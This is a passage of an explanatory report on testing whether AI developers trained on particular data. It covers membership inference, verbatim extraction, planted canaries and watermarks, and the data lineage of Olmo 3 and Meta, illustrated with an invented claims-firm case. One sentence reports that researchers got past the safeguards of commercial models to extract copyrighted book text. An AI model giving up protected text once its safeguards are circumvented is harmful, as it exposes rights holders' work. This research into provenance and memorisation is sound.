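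With 99 unused documents, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01, which a document gets if it outscores them all. A tester who flags only such documents will have a false positive rate of at most 1 percent, provided the assumptions hold.

The framework can also test a whole collection at once by comparing the distribution of its scores with that of unused documents. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can then list suspicious documents while keeping the expected share of wrong entries below a chosen level, such as 10 percent.

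| Case study | Model | Used documents detected at a 1% false positive rate | Used documents listed when at most 10% of entries should be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers, pre-training | Pythia-6.9B | 15.6% | 11–13%, even when the developer used every paper |
| Synthetic text, fine-tuning | Pythia-2.8B, ten passes over 10,000 documents | 15.2% | Under a third |
| Medical questions and answers, fine-tuning | Llama-3.2-3B, two passes over 89,732 records | 53.5% | About 75% when half the collection was used |

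In the worked example, a detection rate of 15.6 percent would give the company 156 correct flags and 90 wrong ones, so 63 percent of the flags would be right. At a detection rate of 53.5 percent, 86 percent of the flags would be right. Niu and colleagues suggest that repeated passes over the fine-tuning data leave a stronger signal. That would make the test more useful to someone who suspects fine-tuning than to someone whose records went once into a corpus of trillions of tokens.

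Detecting that a model was trained on part of a collection is easier than identifying which documents were used. When half of a sample of 100 scientific papers had been in the training data, the collection test detected this essentially every time, but the list of suspected papers included fewer than a tenth of those used. A company might therefore be able to support a claim that some of its documents were used well before it can support a claim about any particular document.

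The number of comparison documents also matters. In the worked example, a company with only 99 unused documents could not produce a reliable list. To keep wrong entries to 10 percent of the list, the procedure would need at least 1,000 of the 10,000 tested documents to reach a p of 0.01, the lowest possible with 99 comparison documents, but only about 140 do.

The guarantees depend on an assumption called exchangeability. Roughly, it means that swapping an unused document under test for one of the comparison documents would make no statistical difference. Niu and colleagues show that if real conditions depart from this ideal by an amount δ, the false positive rate can exceed its limit by up to δ. With a δ of 0.05, a limit of 1 percent becomes 6 percent. In the worked example, that could mean 540 wrong flags alongside the 50 right ones.

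An outsider usually has no way to measure δ, so Zhang and colleagues' objection still applies in a different form. The framework states a condition instead of merely hoping that the comparison documents are suitable, which is an improvement, but someone still has to show that the condition holds. In the case studies, the researchers knew what the models had trained on. For a commercial model, Niu and colleagues suggest using texts published after its release as unused documents, but later texts may differ from earlier ones, a problem they list as an open question. Their medical study shows the risk of a poorly matched comparison set. When the set contained too many long answers, the share of wrong entries rose above 10 percent in collections where few records had been used.

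The method also needs token probabilities and, for fine-tuning, access to the model from before the fine-tuning. Setting the weights requires documents of known status, which Niu and colleagues say might come from the developer. A whistleblower is unlikely to get that help.

### Testing for fine-tuning with text alone

*Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) describes a test that compares the general character of a model's output with that of a company's data, in both meaning and word choice. The test does not use probabilities.

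One method starts with nearly empty prompts, or common openings such as "however", and collects what the model writes. The tester then alters those outputs slightly and uses them as new prompts, until there are about 2,000 samples. The tester avoids prompting with the company's own documents because a model will readily imitate whatever it reads, which could make it look as if it had been trained on them when it hadn't. The same precaution applies to testing a chatbot by hand. The method scores the similarity between the samples and the company's data from 0 to 1, and reports evidence of use only if the lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval is above 0.5.

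Huang and colleagues tried this on three models and three datasets of medical and legal text. They also simulated a developer hiding its use of the data by paraphrasing it or passing its content through a second model. Averaged over a range of reasonable thresholds, the test detected 95.62 percent of the models that had used the data and wrongly flagged 4.38 percent of the others. It also worked on a version of OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano they had fine-tuned on 3,000 medical samples. The training source scored over 0.76, and an unrelated medical source scored about 0.42.

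These results are impressive for a method that needs only text. If one in ten suspected models had used the data, about 71 percent of the accusations would be right. But the researchers chose the thresholds after seeing how these datasets scored, so the error rates may be higher on new ones.

A positive result is also meant to identify the source of the training data, not particular records. In some of the experiments, the comparison data came from the same source as the training data but shared no documents with it, and the researchers counted a positive result as correct. The unrelated sources were also fairly easy to tell apart, such as court judgments from Delaware and Arizona. Two insurers that use the same industry form might be much harder to separate, and a model trained on one insurer's claims could wrongly implicate the other.

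Their paper also gives an example of membership inference failing. The researchers fine-tuned a model on real conversations between doctors and patients, then ran a membership test on those conversations and on others written by ChatGPT, which the model had not trained on. The test wrongly indicated that the model had trained on the ChatGPT conversations, because their simpler prose was easier for the model to predict.

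### Why extraction is stronger evidence

Extraction means getting a model to reproduce long passages of its training data. Zhang and colleagues accept it as sound evidence, under mild assumptions, because a model trained without the text would almost never produce a long, unusual passage word for word. The tester therefore doesn't need to know how such a model would have scored the text.

Zhang and colleagues give a rough formula for the chance of a false match: the number of prompts the tester tries, divided by the number of plausible continuations. "1 2 3 4" has only one plausible continuation, so an output of "5 6 7 8" proves nothing. But the opening words of a news report about a secret intelligence finding could continue in countless ways, so if the model produces the article's next thirty words exactly, luck is not a serious explanation. If the prompt contains the text, however, the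 model may just be copying. Good extraction evidence therefore has a short prompt and a long, unpredictable output of about 50 tokens or more. Zhang and colleagues found no reported false positives in earlier studies that followed such rules.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 downloadable models for memorised text from 50 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter book.

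*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) then tested commercial models using only their text output. It measured how much of a book came back in long, nearly word-for-word blocks. For the first Harry Potter book, the figure was 95.8 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent for Grok 3 and 4.0 percent for GPT-4.1. Claude and GPT-4.1 produced the text only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards, and GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue. Its low figure may therefore reflect its refusals more than its training data.

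Extraction results for famous books don't generalise well to company records. Passages from Harry Potter appear all over the web, and models memorise repeated text far more readily than text that appears only once. A claim form that appeared once in the training data probably couldn't be extracted, so failing to extract it is very weak evidence that the developer didn't use it.

Successful extraction is also limited as evidence, because a model can complete a passage word for word without having trained on that exact passage. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) identified passages that a model could complete word for word, removed the training samples containing them, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete many of the passages, often because near-copies had survived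 the removal and sometimes because shorter overlapping pieces were enough to reconstruct the text.

The new model did not invent those passages, so the finding doesn't help a developer that claims it never had anything like them. But it does mean that when a model recites a document, that is strong evidence that the developer trained on the text or something like it, and much weaker evidence that the developer trained on a particular copy. If a model recites a memo that a company sold to a data broker, the text may have come from an email that quoted the memo, or from a recipient who posted it online.

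### What the clerk could test

Suppose the claims firm's staff in the invented case can use the supplier's form-reading software, which returns only text. The clerk couldn't run tests that need probabilities, but could still try extraction on form 845210, the water-damage claim, if the firm agrees.

The claimant's own words and the policy number are better to test than the form's standard wording, which any model that has seen insurance forms could complete. Suppose policy numbers have six digits, all million combinations are equally likely, and the clerk tries ten prompts that don't contain the number. A model that had never seen the form would produce the right number by luck in about one in 100,000 such tests. If the firm ran the same test on all 1,200,000 forms, it should expect about 12 lucky matches, so the clerk should write down which form to test before starting. If the insurer issues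 numbers in sequence, they are easier to guess and lucky matches are more likely.

If the supplier gave the firm access to probabilities, the firm would still have difficulty finding comparable unused forms. The nightly job exports whatever is in the queue, so there may be almost no forms from the same months that weren't exported. Forms from the following January would describe different storms. The 600 forms that the supplier never acknowledged are not a reliable comparison group, because some of them may have arrived. The firm could have avoided this problem by planting random markers in the forms before export.

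To rule out retrieval, the supplier would also have to disconnect the software from the database of live claims before the test.

Even then, a successful extraction would not by itself show a breach, because the contract lets the supplier use de-identified forms to improve this software. But if the disconnected software produced the claimant's name from a prompt containing only their unusual description of the leak, the supplier probably trained it on a form with the name still attached, which the contract does not allow.

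## Planting markers before data is released

Before its records leave, a company can add a marker to them, such as a random string, which researchers call a canary. It can later check whether a model predicts that string unusually well. This is a much better test than any that works on unmarked data. Unlike membership inference on ordinary records, it has a reliable limit on its false positive rate, because the company knows which other strings it could have planted and can compare the model's scores for all of them.

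Planting markers to catch copying is older than AI. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) mentions maps with a fictitious street and dictionaries with made-up names, which exposed anyone who copied them. Reddit's test post worked similarly, because a retrieval system repeats what it finds. But training mixes the marker with trillions of other tokens, so detecting it in a trained model usually takes statistical analysis.

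### The procedure

1. The owner fixes a list of candidate strings, such as a million random twelve-character codes. Software picks one, with an equal chance for each.
2. The owner deposits a sealed record of the list, the chosen string and the planned test with a third party. A hash will do, if the owner adds a long secret number before computing it. Otherwise, anyone with the list could hash all million candidates and find the match.
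3. The owner places the string in the data, somewhere that software will copy it but people won't read it. Zhang and colleagues suggest a part of a web page's code that browsers don't display. Meeus and colleagues checked that a standard web crawler picks up text hidden this way.
4. The owner logs every release, with the file, date, recipient and string.
5. When a model comes out, a tester scores every string on the list in the same way, with search and file lookup switched off, and notes where the true string ranks.

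The sealed record stops an owner from testing the model first, finding a string it happens to predict well, and claiming to have planted it. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2025), the third party also issues the candidate strings, so that no two owners get the same one. The owner plants one at random and keeps the rest for comparison.

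Giving each recipient a different string helps, because a string that only one supplier received narrows the search for the source considerably. Li and colleagues put 50 different marks into one training set and found that the marks didn't weaken each other.

### The k/N bound

Suppose there are N strings on the list, and the tester counts a result as a hit if the true string ranks in the top k. If the owner drew the string uniformly and the model never saw it:

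Probability of a hit ≤ k ÷ N

Zhang and colleagues give a short proof. Any finished model ranks the N strings in some order, and at most k of them can be in the top k. If the draw had no influence on that order, the chance that it picked one of those k is at most k/N. This holds for any model trained without the string, so nobody needs to know what was in the training data or train a second model. It holds even if the model ranks certain strings unusually high, because the bound already includes the chance of drawing one of them.

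For example, a given string has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of ranking in the top 10 of 1,000,000 strings by luck.

That figure is not the probability that the developer is innocent, which also depends on the other evidence. But even if there was only a 1 percent chance beforehand that the developer had trained on the records, a hit from a test that detects half of such cases would raise the chance to about 99.8 percent.

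#### What the proof assumes

The code must be drawn uniformly at random. An employee who makes up a "random" code may include a date or the company's initials, which could make the code easier for a model to predict than the alternatives.

The draw must also be independent of the model, unless the model trained on the marked data. The string should therefore be meaningless, because other people are unlikely to quote twelve random characters. A published novel fails the independence condition because other people write about it.

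The bound also fails if the tester chooses k after seeing the result or reports only the model that gave a hit. If the owner tests 50 models with the string above, the chance of at least one false hit rises to as much as 1 in 2,000. Scoring a long list takes time, so the tester can instead compare the true string with a random sample of the others. But with a sample of 999, the bound is only 1 in 1,000 even if the true string ranks first.

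#### Combining weak results

An owner with several markers doesn't need any of them to rank near the very top. Suppose a company plants 20, each drawn separately from its own list of 1,000, and counts a rank in the top 100 as a hit. Each marker then has at most a 10 percent chance of a false hit, so a model that never saw them should produce about two. The probability of 8 or more hits is:

Σ C(20, i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(20 − i), for i from 8 to 20, ≈ 0.0004

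C(20, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 20 markers are hits. The result is about 1 in 2,400, even though a single string ranked 90th out of 1,000 would be weak evidence on its own.

All 20 tests use the same model, but their false hits are still independent because the markers were drawn independently. One string pasted into 20 files counts as only one marker, because it was drawn once.

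### How much marking each method needs

The bound limits false alarms, but it doesn't guarantee that the test will detect a marker the developer did train on. Detection depends on the model memorising the marker, which usually takes repetition.

Li and colleagues use random strings of invisible characters as marks. They split each mark into a cue and a reply, and place these in alternating stretches of a document. The tester later prompts the model with text containing the cue and checks whether it outputs the reply.

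Meeus and colleagues used model-generated "trap" sentences, which the owner repeats inside a document. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) instead repeated an invented fact, such as "Heritage Pie" coming from Argentina, across differently worded documents. The tester checks whether the trained model assigns Argentina a higher probability than other countries.

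A statistical watermark spreads a faint pattern over many records, so no single passage has to be repeated. *STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) uses a language model to rewrite each record several times, with a different secret key nudging its choice of words each time. The owner releases one version of each record, keeps the others private, and later tests whether the suspect model predicts the released versions better than the private ones. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) draws 250 pairs of common words at random and edits the records so that the words in each pair appear together more often. The tester then checks whether those pairs also appear together unusually often in text the model generates. The limit on false positives has the same basis as k/N, because the owner's random draw can't have affected a model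 that never saw the edited records.

| Marker | Amount in the training data | Result | Tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap sentence of 100 tokens (Meeus and colleagues) | 1,000 copies in one book | Ranked a used trap above an unused one 75% of the time (guessing gives 50%) | Word probabilities |
| Invented fact (Cui and colleagues) | 256 documents among 100 million tokens | Significant at the 5% level | Word probabilities, or answers to questions after fine-tuning |
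| Invisible string (Li and colleagues) | 40 to 60 documents out of 1,000 | About 29 of 30 marks found, with no false hits | Text only |
| Rewritten records (Rastogi and colleagues) | About 600 records, once each | p-values of about 0.001 | Word probabilities |
| Word pairs (Huang and colleagues) | 1,000 records | Found in 58 of 60 runs at the 5% level | Text only |

Although the invisible-string test used only 40 documents, each mark appeared about 10 times in a typical poem and 46 times in a news article, and training passed over the documents three times. Trap sentences are the oldest of these methods and had the hardest test, which used a model trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens. In that test, 100 copies of a 50-token sentence were practically undetectable.

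Rastogi and colleagues' result is the most encouraging for someone whose records went into pre-training once. Their test found all four sets of records, even though each made up less than 0.001 percent of the tokens. But the run continued training an existing model and had only 6.7 billion tokens, about 3,000 times fewer than the pre-training run for *JoyAI-LLM Flash*. The signal weakened as the researchers added data. It weakened only slightly between 4 and 6 billion tokens, but the decline may not stay this slow into the trillions. Huang and colleagues also report that the method's false positive rate can exceed its stated level for some choices of keys.

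Results also vary between research teams. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) describes another text-only watermark that was still detectable after further training on 2.94 million unmarked samples, with a p-value of about 10⁻³⁶. When Huang and colleagues tested that watermark on their sets of 1,000 exam questions, they detected it in only 36 of 60 runs.

Huang and colleagues also diluted their marked records with unmarked text. They could still detect the marks in all four models when the marked records made up 3.3 percent of the fine-tuning tokens, but only in the two larger models at 0.7 percent. The invented clerk's forms would make up about 0.7 percent of a late training phase like the one in *Think Twice*, so a watermark in them would be near the limit of what this test can detect.

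### How a marker gets lost

Repetition helps a model memorise a marker, but developers try to remove repetition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical process. Software first removes exact copies, then groups documents that share many short runs of tokens, and finally counts the edits needed to turn one document into another. If two are similar enough, it discards the one with the lower priority. It does this across all sources, so sending copies by several routes doesn't help.

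A short string inside otherwise different documents can survive this kind of filtering. In Cui and colleagues' tests, a filter for long repeated passages removed about half the copies of an identical 100-token text but missed random strings of 10 characters. A harsher filter, meant to imitate a developer hunting for markers, caught both but missed the invented facts, because each document was worded differently. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) tries a similar approach with trap sentences, using varied copies instead of exact ones. If a filter discards whole claim forms as near-copies, it also removes any markers in them.

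Invisible marks seem to survive quality filters. Li and colleagues rebuilt six public data-cleaning pipelines, and the marks survived all six. File formats did more damage. Only 20 of 130 invisible characters survived in a PDF with one font, and only 2 with another. A scanned image would contain none. A developer who knows about the marks can also delete every invisible character with a simple filter.

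De-identification may remove a random string because it looks like a policy or account number, and the rest of the record could then go into training without the marker. A watermark in ordinary wording would be more likely to survive, but could still be lost if the developer has another model rewrite the text. Huang and colleagues could usually still find their word pairs after deleting words or swapping in synonyms, but they accept that thorough rewriting can destroy any such pattern. An invented fact, such as one placing Heritage Pie in Argentina, should hold up better because a good paraphrase keeps the facts.

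Testers who can't get word probabilities from a model have to use text-only tests, which often work only if the text is repeated more times in the training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models on texts inserted between 1 and 256 times. For Wikipedia passages in one of the larger models, word probabilities revealed memorisation at 4 copies, while a test based on reproducing the text first detected it at 16.

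A marker can also reach a model by another route. If a claims handler posts a marked form on a public forum, any developer that crawls the forum may train on the string. The test would correctly rule out chance, but the owner could still name the wrong source. Someone could also copy a known marker into unrelated data to frame a developer, and Li and colleagues say their method can't prevent this. Owners should therefore keep the string secret until the test is over, and search the web for it before accusing anyone.

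### Why a missing marker proves little

A model can train on a marker and later forget it. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. Texts inserted only during the last quarter were easier to recover than those spread over the whole run. A data owner cannot control when a developer uses the data or how much other text surrounds it.

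The developer may also have removed the string and kept the record. Or it may have used the records only in a practice environment, which may leave no memorised wording to find. Even in Li and colleagues' favourable conditions, one mark produced no replies from a model that had trained on it.

The more often a test finds markers that developers did use, the more a negative result should lower the suspicion that a developer used the data. Suppose an outsider starts with a 50 percent suspicion and the test almost never gives a false hit. If the test finds 10 percent of used markers, a negative result should lower the suspicion only to about 47 percent. If it finds 95 percent, the same result should lower it to about 5 percent. An outsider who doesn't know how the developer processed the data will rarely know which detection rate is closer to the truth.

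### Who can plant one

Markers rarely help a lone whistleblower, because the data has usually been released by the time anyone becomes suspicious, and none of these methods works on records released unmarked. In the invented case, the clerk cannot mark the forms that the supplier already has.

The clerk could add a string to tonight's batch, but shouldn't. The forms belong to the firm and its clients, and an insurer may need them as evidence in a dispute. Altering them without authority could get the clerk fired and, depending on the country, break laws on computer misuse or falsifying records. It would also give the firm a reason to question everything else the clerk had recorded. Even the owner of official documents may have to leave them unmarked, because invisible characters change the underlying file, which Li and colleagues note may be unacceptable in such documents.

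The clerk can suggest that the firm mark future exports. The firm could add a meaningless "print code" to each form, with a new random string for every nightly batch. Each string would go out 4,800 times, and Meeus and colleagues could detect trap sentences repeated far fewer times than that. The supplier's filters might remove many copies, however. Detecting a string in the supplier's form-reading software would suggest training that the contract may well allow. It would be much more serious to find one in another company's chatbot, because the firm could show from its log that it had sent those strings only to the supplier.

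A website operator is in a better position than the clerk, because they can hide strings in their own pages without anyone's permission. They can also give each crawler a different string and use the server log to see which crawler collected which.

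## Why large training pipelines are hard to trace

Outsiders can't follow the clerk's forms after the supplier acknowledges receiving them. An engineer at the supplier can see more, but may still be unable to tell what happened to a particular form. Software makes billions of small decisions about text between storage and training, often without recording whose text it was.

### One web page's path through Olmo 3

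Commercial developers rarely describe these steps in detail, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) explains how Ai2 built a family of language models whose data, code and training logs anyone can download. Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The table tracks those pages through the steps.

| Step | Web pages left | Information lost | What a developer could keep |
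|---|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | 252.6 billion | Layout and page code | Web address and crawl date |
| Filtering | 38.7 billion | The removed pages, and the reason for removing each | A label naming the rule that removed each page |
| Removing exact duplicates | 12.8 billion | Where the other copies came from | The addresses of all copies |
| Removing near-duplicates | 9.8 billion | Older versions | A group number linking the versions |
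| Cutting repeated passages | 9.7 billion | Parts of pages | The position of each cut |
| Mixing | 3.15 billion | Why this page went in | Its topic, score and number of copies |
| Splitting into tokens | Same | Where each document starts and ends | An index from token positions to documents |
| Shuffling | Same | The original order | The new order, or the random seed that produced it |
| Training | Same | Each page's separate effect | A log of which text the model read at each step |

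Suppose a repair company posted a guide in 2016 to drying out a flooded kitchen. Ai2 started with 104 Common Crawl snapshots covering 2013 to 2024, so the guide could appear in the collection many times. Text extraction keeps the words but discards the page's code, which may name the author or the licence.

Filtering then removes about 85 percent of the pages. Rules about length removed 103.4 billion and rules about symbols another 56.5 billion. If the guide is removed at this point, it may be recorded only as part of a total, and the totals are approximate. The removals that Ettinger and colleagues list add up to 216.9 billion, which would leave 35.7 billion pages instead of the reported 38.7 billion. Their percentages suggest that the true starting figure was nearer 256 billion. Nobody could use counts with a gap of three billion pages to account for a single page, though the gap hardly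 matters for building a model.

Removing duplicates obscures the source of text more than any other step. When several pages have identical text, the software keeps one "arbitrarily". It then looks for near-copies, such as the same article under a different header, and keeps the version that Common Crawl collected most recently. If another website copied the guide in 2023, the surviving version may have that website's address. The developer could then truthfully say that it used no page from the repair company's site, even though its model had trained on the company's guide.

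The last round of duplicate removal cut passages of 500 bytes or more that recurred across pages, which made up 14 percent of the text. This step might remove the guide's standard paragraph of contact details, which would also change the guide's hash.

Next, software sorted the pages into 24 topics and 20 quality levels. Ai2 trained many small models on different mixtures to find good proportions, then repeated the best pages in a topic up to seven times and left out the worst (the bottom 40 percent, in one published example). The guide's chances of inclusion therefore depended on an automatic score and on how much similar text there was. About one page in 80 reached the final mix. The share of distinct pages is probably lower because the count seems to include repeats. The mix contains 526 million code files, drawn from a pool of only 167 million.

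Splitting the guide into tokens loses nothing, since software can turn tokens back into text. But developers commonly join documents end to end and cut the result into blocks of equal length (8,192 tokens in Olmo 3). The guide might share a block with a recipe and half a football report. Without an index, an engineer would have to search for the guide's wording to find it.

Training makes the guide's effect much harder to isolate. The smaller of the two main models was trained with about 1.4 million parameter updates, each using about 4.2 million tokens. A 250-token text is about 1/16,800 of the tokens in an update, and the software combines its effect with the effects of the other text before changing any parameter.

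The larger model's pre-training stopped after 5.5 trillion of a planned 5.93 trillion tokens, so that run may not have used some pages in the mix. Ettinger and colleagues explain in a footnote that the published mixes are reconstructions of what the training runs sampled.

A developer can keep a much stricter record of the last two steps. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model whose training anyone can replay one step at a time. The order of the text depends only on a random seed and the lists of data files, so each training step uses the same text on any machine.

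Their software also forces every chip to add numbers in the same order. Otherwise, different chips could get slightly different totals from the same numbers, because computers round their results and the rounding depends on the order. With the order fixed, an auditor can check that a published training step produced exactly the published parameters. This is very strong evidence of what text the model was trained on, but not of whose text it was.

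#### Personal information in PDFs

Ai2 handled PDFs separately, which matters because companies keep many of their documents in that format. Its crawler collected 238 million PDFs, mostly by starting from academic sites, and 156 million remained after Ai2 removed unsuitable files and near-copies. Another model then flagged personal information on the first page of each, and a smaller one identified the type of document from its first 5,000 characters. Ai2 kept personal details in documents meant for the public, such as authors' names on research papers, and removed documents such as bank statements.

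This filter removed 4.9 percent of the PDFs. It should have removed a claim form posted online by mistake, but it might have missed a form in the appendix of a long public report, since neither model read that far. Further filtering left 108 million PDFs and deleted web addresses from their text. Those addresses could have helped someone work out where a document came from.

### Rewriting, resale and merged datasets

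The steps above keep most of a document's wording, so a search can still find it. But after pre-training, Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on a further 100 billion tokens. About 58 percent of these came from sources it labels synthetic, meaning that software or another model generated or rewrote the text. For one of these sources, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini turned Reddit posts and comments into multiple-choice questions. A question might preserve what a commenter knew about burst pipes without repeating any of the comment's phrases, and a search for the comment's wording would then fail. Ai2 could still trace the question if it had stored the original post's identifier with it.

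Other examples came from prompting GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, also OpenAI models, to write out their reasoning. Ai2 can publish all of these examples, but not the training data behind the models that wrote them. If an example repeated a detail from a private record, the detail could be traced through Ai2's data lineage only as far as the OpenAI model that wrote it.

Data brokers cause a similar break before the pipeline starts. A broker can combine several companies' archives, replace the names, renumber the records and sell the result as one product. The buyer's lineage records, even if complete, may then start with the broker's file. To trace a record further back, someone would need the broker's table matching old record numbers to new ones, which the broker may have deleted to protect the people in the records.

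Developers also build public datasets from other public datasets. Olmo 3's scientific papers from the arXiv website came from a collection called Proof-Pile-2, which had taken them from another called RedPajama. Datasets may also contain the same pages. *Beyond IceBERT* (2026), which describes models trained on Icelandic text, reports that 84 percent of the documents in one web dataset had a near-copy in another source. When the developers added one more dataset, they removed its duplicates last so that the earlier sources kept all their documents. A page's recorded source can therefore depend on the order in which developers processed the datasets.

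Finally, developers delete intermediate files, often to save storage or to keep a promise about personal data. Missing files are therefore not evidence of wrongdoing. But without the intermediate files, an engineer may not be able to tell whether a form failed a filter or never reached it.

A pipeline can label unsuitable text instead of deleting it. *DenseOn with the LateOn* (2026), a paper on search models, describes a pipeline whose developers published all 1.4 billion pairs of page titles and texts with the filter results attached, although only 665 million passed. A company with private records could keep such labels internally. If it also had to delete the records, it could keep only a hash of each one and the reason for its removal.

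Deleting a source file may leave other copies behind. In Bloomberg Government's *Trade Secrets Risk Exiting a One-Way Door* (2026), Justin Pierce and Brandon Phemester of the law firm Venable point out that a document pasted into an AI tool may survive in logs, stored summaries or embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). They think most leaks of trade secrets happen through this kind of everyday use rather than during training.

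### How many of the clerk's forms would survive

Suppose the supplier in the invented case passes the clerk's forms to a developer whose pipeline first removes duplicates. The rates below are also invented.

| Step | Share kept | Forms left |
|---|---|---|
| Exported by the firm | | 1,200,000 |
| Duplicate removal | 70% | 840,000 |
| Filtering | 40% | 336,000 |
| Sampling for the mix | 25% | 84,000 |

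At the end, 84,000 forms remain, or 7 percent. The clerk would be right that the developer trained on the firm's forms, but form 845210, the water-damage claim, would have only about a 7 percent chance of being among the forms used.

The forms would also be hard to notice. The original 300 million tokens are 0.002 percent of a corpus of 15 trillion, or one token in 50,000. The surviving forms contain 21 million tokens, about one in 700,000. An engineer who read 10,000 random passages of 250 tokens would have about a 1.4 percent chance of coming across one. An investigator should therefore treat an engineer's honest report of never seeing an insurance form in the dataset as very weak evidence that it contained none.

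Real losses would probably be less uniform than this. The forms share a layout, so a rule that rejects one may reject nearly all of them. Olmo 3's pipeline, for example, discards PDFs in which more than 20 percent of the text is numbers. A developer with a similar rule might use none of the forms, or might exempt the whole batch if it wanted insurance examples. The figure of 84,000 shows how quickly losses add up, but it would be a poor estimate for a particular company.

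### What Facebook's engineers could not trace

The best-known evidence that insiders lose track of data dates from 2021 and concerns Facebook's user data, not language model training. That year, privacy engineers on Facebook's advertising team wrote an internal memo about new privacy laws, and *Facebook Doesn't Know What It Does With Your Data* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2022) reported on a leaked copy. The engineers compared user data to ink poured into a lake and asked how anyone could get it back into the bottle. They wrote that they could not confidently make promises such as "we will not use X data for Y purpose".

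People want that kind of promise from an AI developer. Facebook told Vice, which published the report, that the memo left out the company's extensive controls and that it was inaccurate to treat the memo as proof of breaking privacy law. Company representatives acknowledged that Facebook did not have technical control over every piece of data, but said that some data already had an opt-out flag that travelled with it. The engineers were also using the memo to argue for new systems, so they had a reason to stress the problem. But they were describing systems they worked on, and Facebook's reply didn't contradict their main point about tracing.

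In March 2022, two engineers from Meta, formerly Facebook, testified in a lawsuit over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained Facebook users' data. A court-appointed expert, Daniel Garrie, wanted to know what personal data 55 of Facebook's subsystems might hold. According to The Intercept (2022), Eugene Zarashaw, an engineering director, doubted that any single person could answer. Garrie said someone must have a diagram of where the data was stored. Zarashaw replied that Facebook's engineers produced few such documents and that "the code is its own design document often".

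A Meta spokesperson said it was no surprise that a single engineer didn't know where all user data was stored. That is a fair reply, and Zarashaw had also said that a significant team effort could produce an answer. The testimony therefore shows that tracing the data would have been slow and expensive, but not that it was impossible. One employee's "I don't know" and a spokesperson's "we don't do that" are both weak evidence, because each person may be sincere without having checked the systems.

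### Meta's later lineage systems

Meta has since built Policy Zones, the kind of system its engineers lacked. It enforces limits on the purposes data may be used for while software is processing it (Meta, 2024). Engineers first had to find out where the data went so they knew where to apply those limits. Meta (2025) says that listing and labelling its millions of data assets, such as tables and models, took several years.

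Meta's lineage system combines several kinds of evidence. One program reads Meta's code to find routes that data could take, although some of that code may never run. Another samples real data as it enters and leaves a process, then compares the two. In Meta's example, which uses the religion field in Facebook Dating, the system records a high-confidence link if "Atheist" goes in and "Atheist" comes out. If "Catholic" and "Christian" go in and the output is a count of 2, nothing matches, so the system records a low-confidence link that a person may need to review. Rewriting a claim form with another model could cause the same difficulty, because the output may depend on the form without repeating any of it.

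Meta's tracing system reads the settings of each AI training job to identify its input tables. It can then link a table of dating profiles to the model that ranks possible matches. This works well for finding out whether a model used a table, but finding out whether it used a particular person's row also requires knowing which rows the job read and which it filtered out.

Meta (2025) later described using the system for its generative AI products, such as its AI glasses. The trade publication InfoQ (2026), citing Meta's engineers, reports that the system covers AI training as well as finished products. In their talk *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis*, Meta engineers Jha and Aydin describe a map with billions of links between data assets.

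These accounts all come from Meta, so they are better evidence of how the system is designed than of how many links it misses. But they show that the 2021 memo is a poor guide to what Meta can trace today. A large company can add lineage tracking to existing systems if it is willing to spend years on it, and a company that builds it in from the start should have an easier time.

### Matching a model's output to its training text

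When a developer keeps all its training text, tracing can also start from the model's output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an answer from one of Ai2's models with that model's full training data. For an earlier Olmo model, that data came to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

Reading all that text for every answer would take too long, so the tool uses an index called a suffix array. It lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. To find a phrase, the tool starts in the middle of the list, checks whether the phrase comes earlier or later, and repeats this with that half. Even with 4.6 trillion entries, this takes about 42 steps.

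The tool finds the longest run of words starting at each point in the answer that also appears in the training data. It discards runs contained in longer ones and keeps those least likely to be common phrases, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each run and ranks them by how closely their subject fits the conversation. Finding the matches and retrieving the documents took about 4.5 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens.

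In one example, the model wrote that "the space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool found the same words in the model's training data. Users can also see the original URL of most web documents. This would help an outside whistleblower far more than testing a chatbot without access to its training data.

Still, a match shows that the text was in the training data, not that it caused the answer. The model may have learned the fact from hundreds of differently worded pages, and might have written the same sentence without the page the tool displays. Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret the retrieved documents as causes of an answer, or even as evidence that the answer is true. If a phrase occurs in more than ten places, the tool picks ten at random, so it may not show the page that influenced the answer most.

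The tool can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that the tool performed poorly on longer pieces of code after researchers renamed the variables, because each new name split a match into shorter ones that many other files shared. Similarly, if the supplier de-identifies a claim form by replacing the claimant's name, street and policy number with codes, the longest remaining matches may be the form's standard wording.

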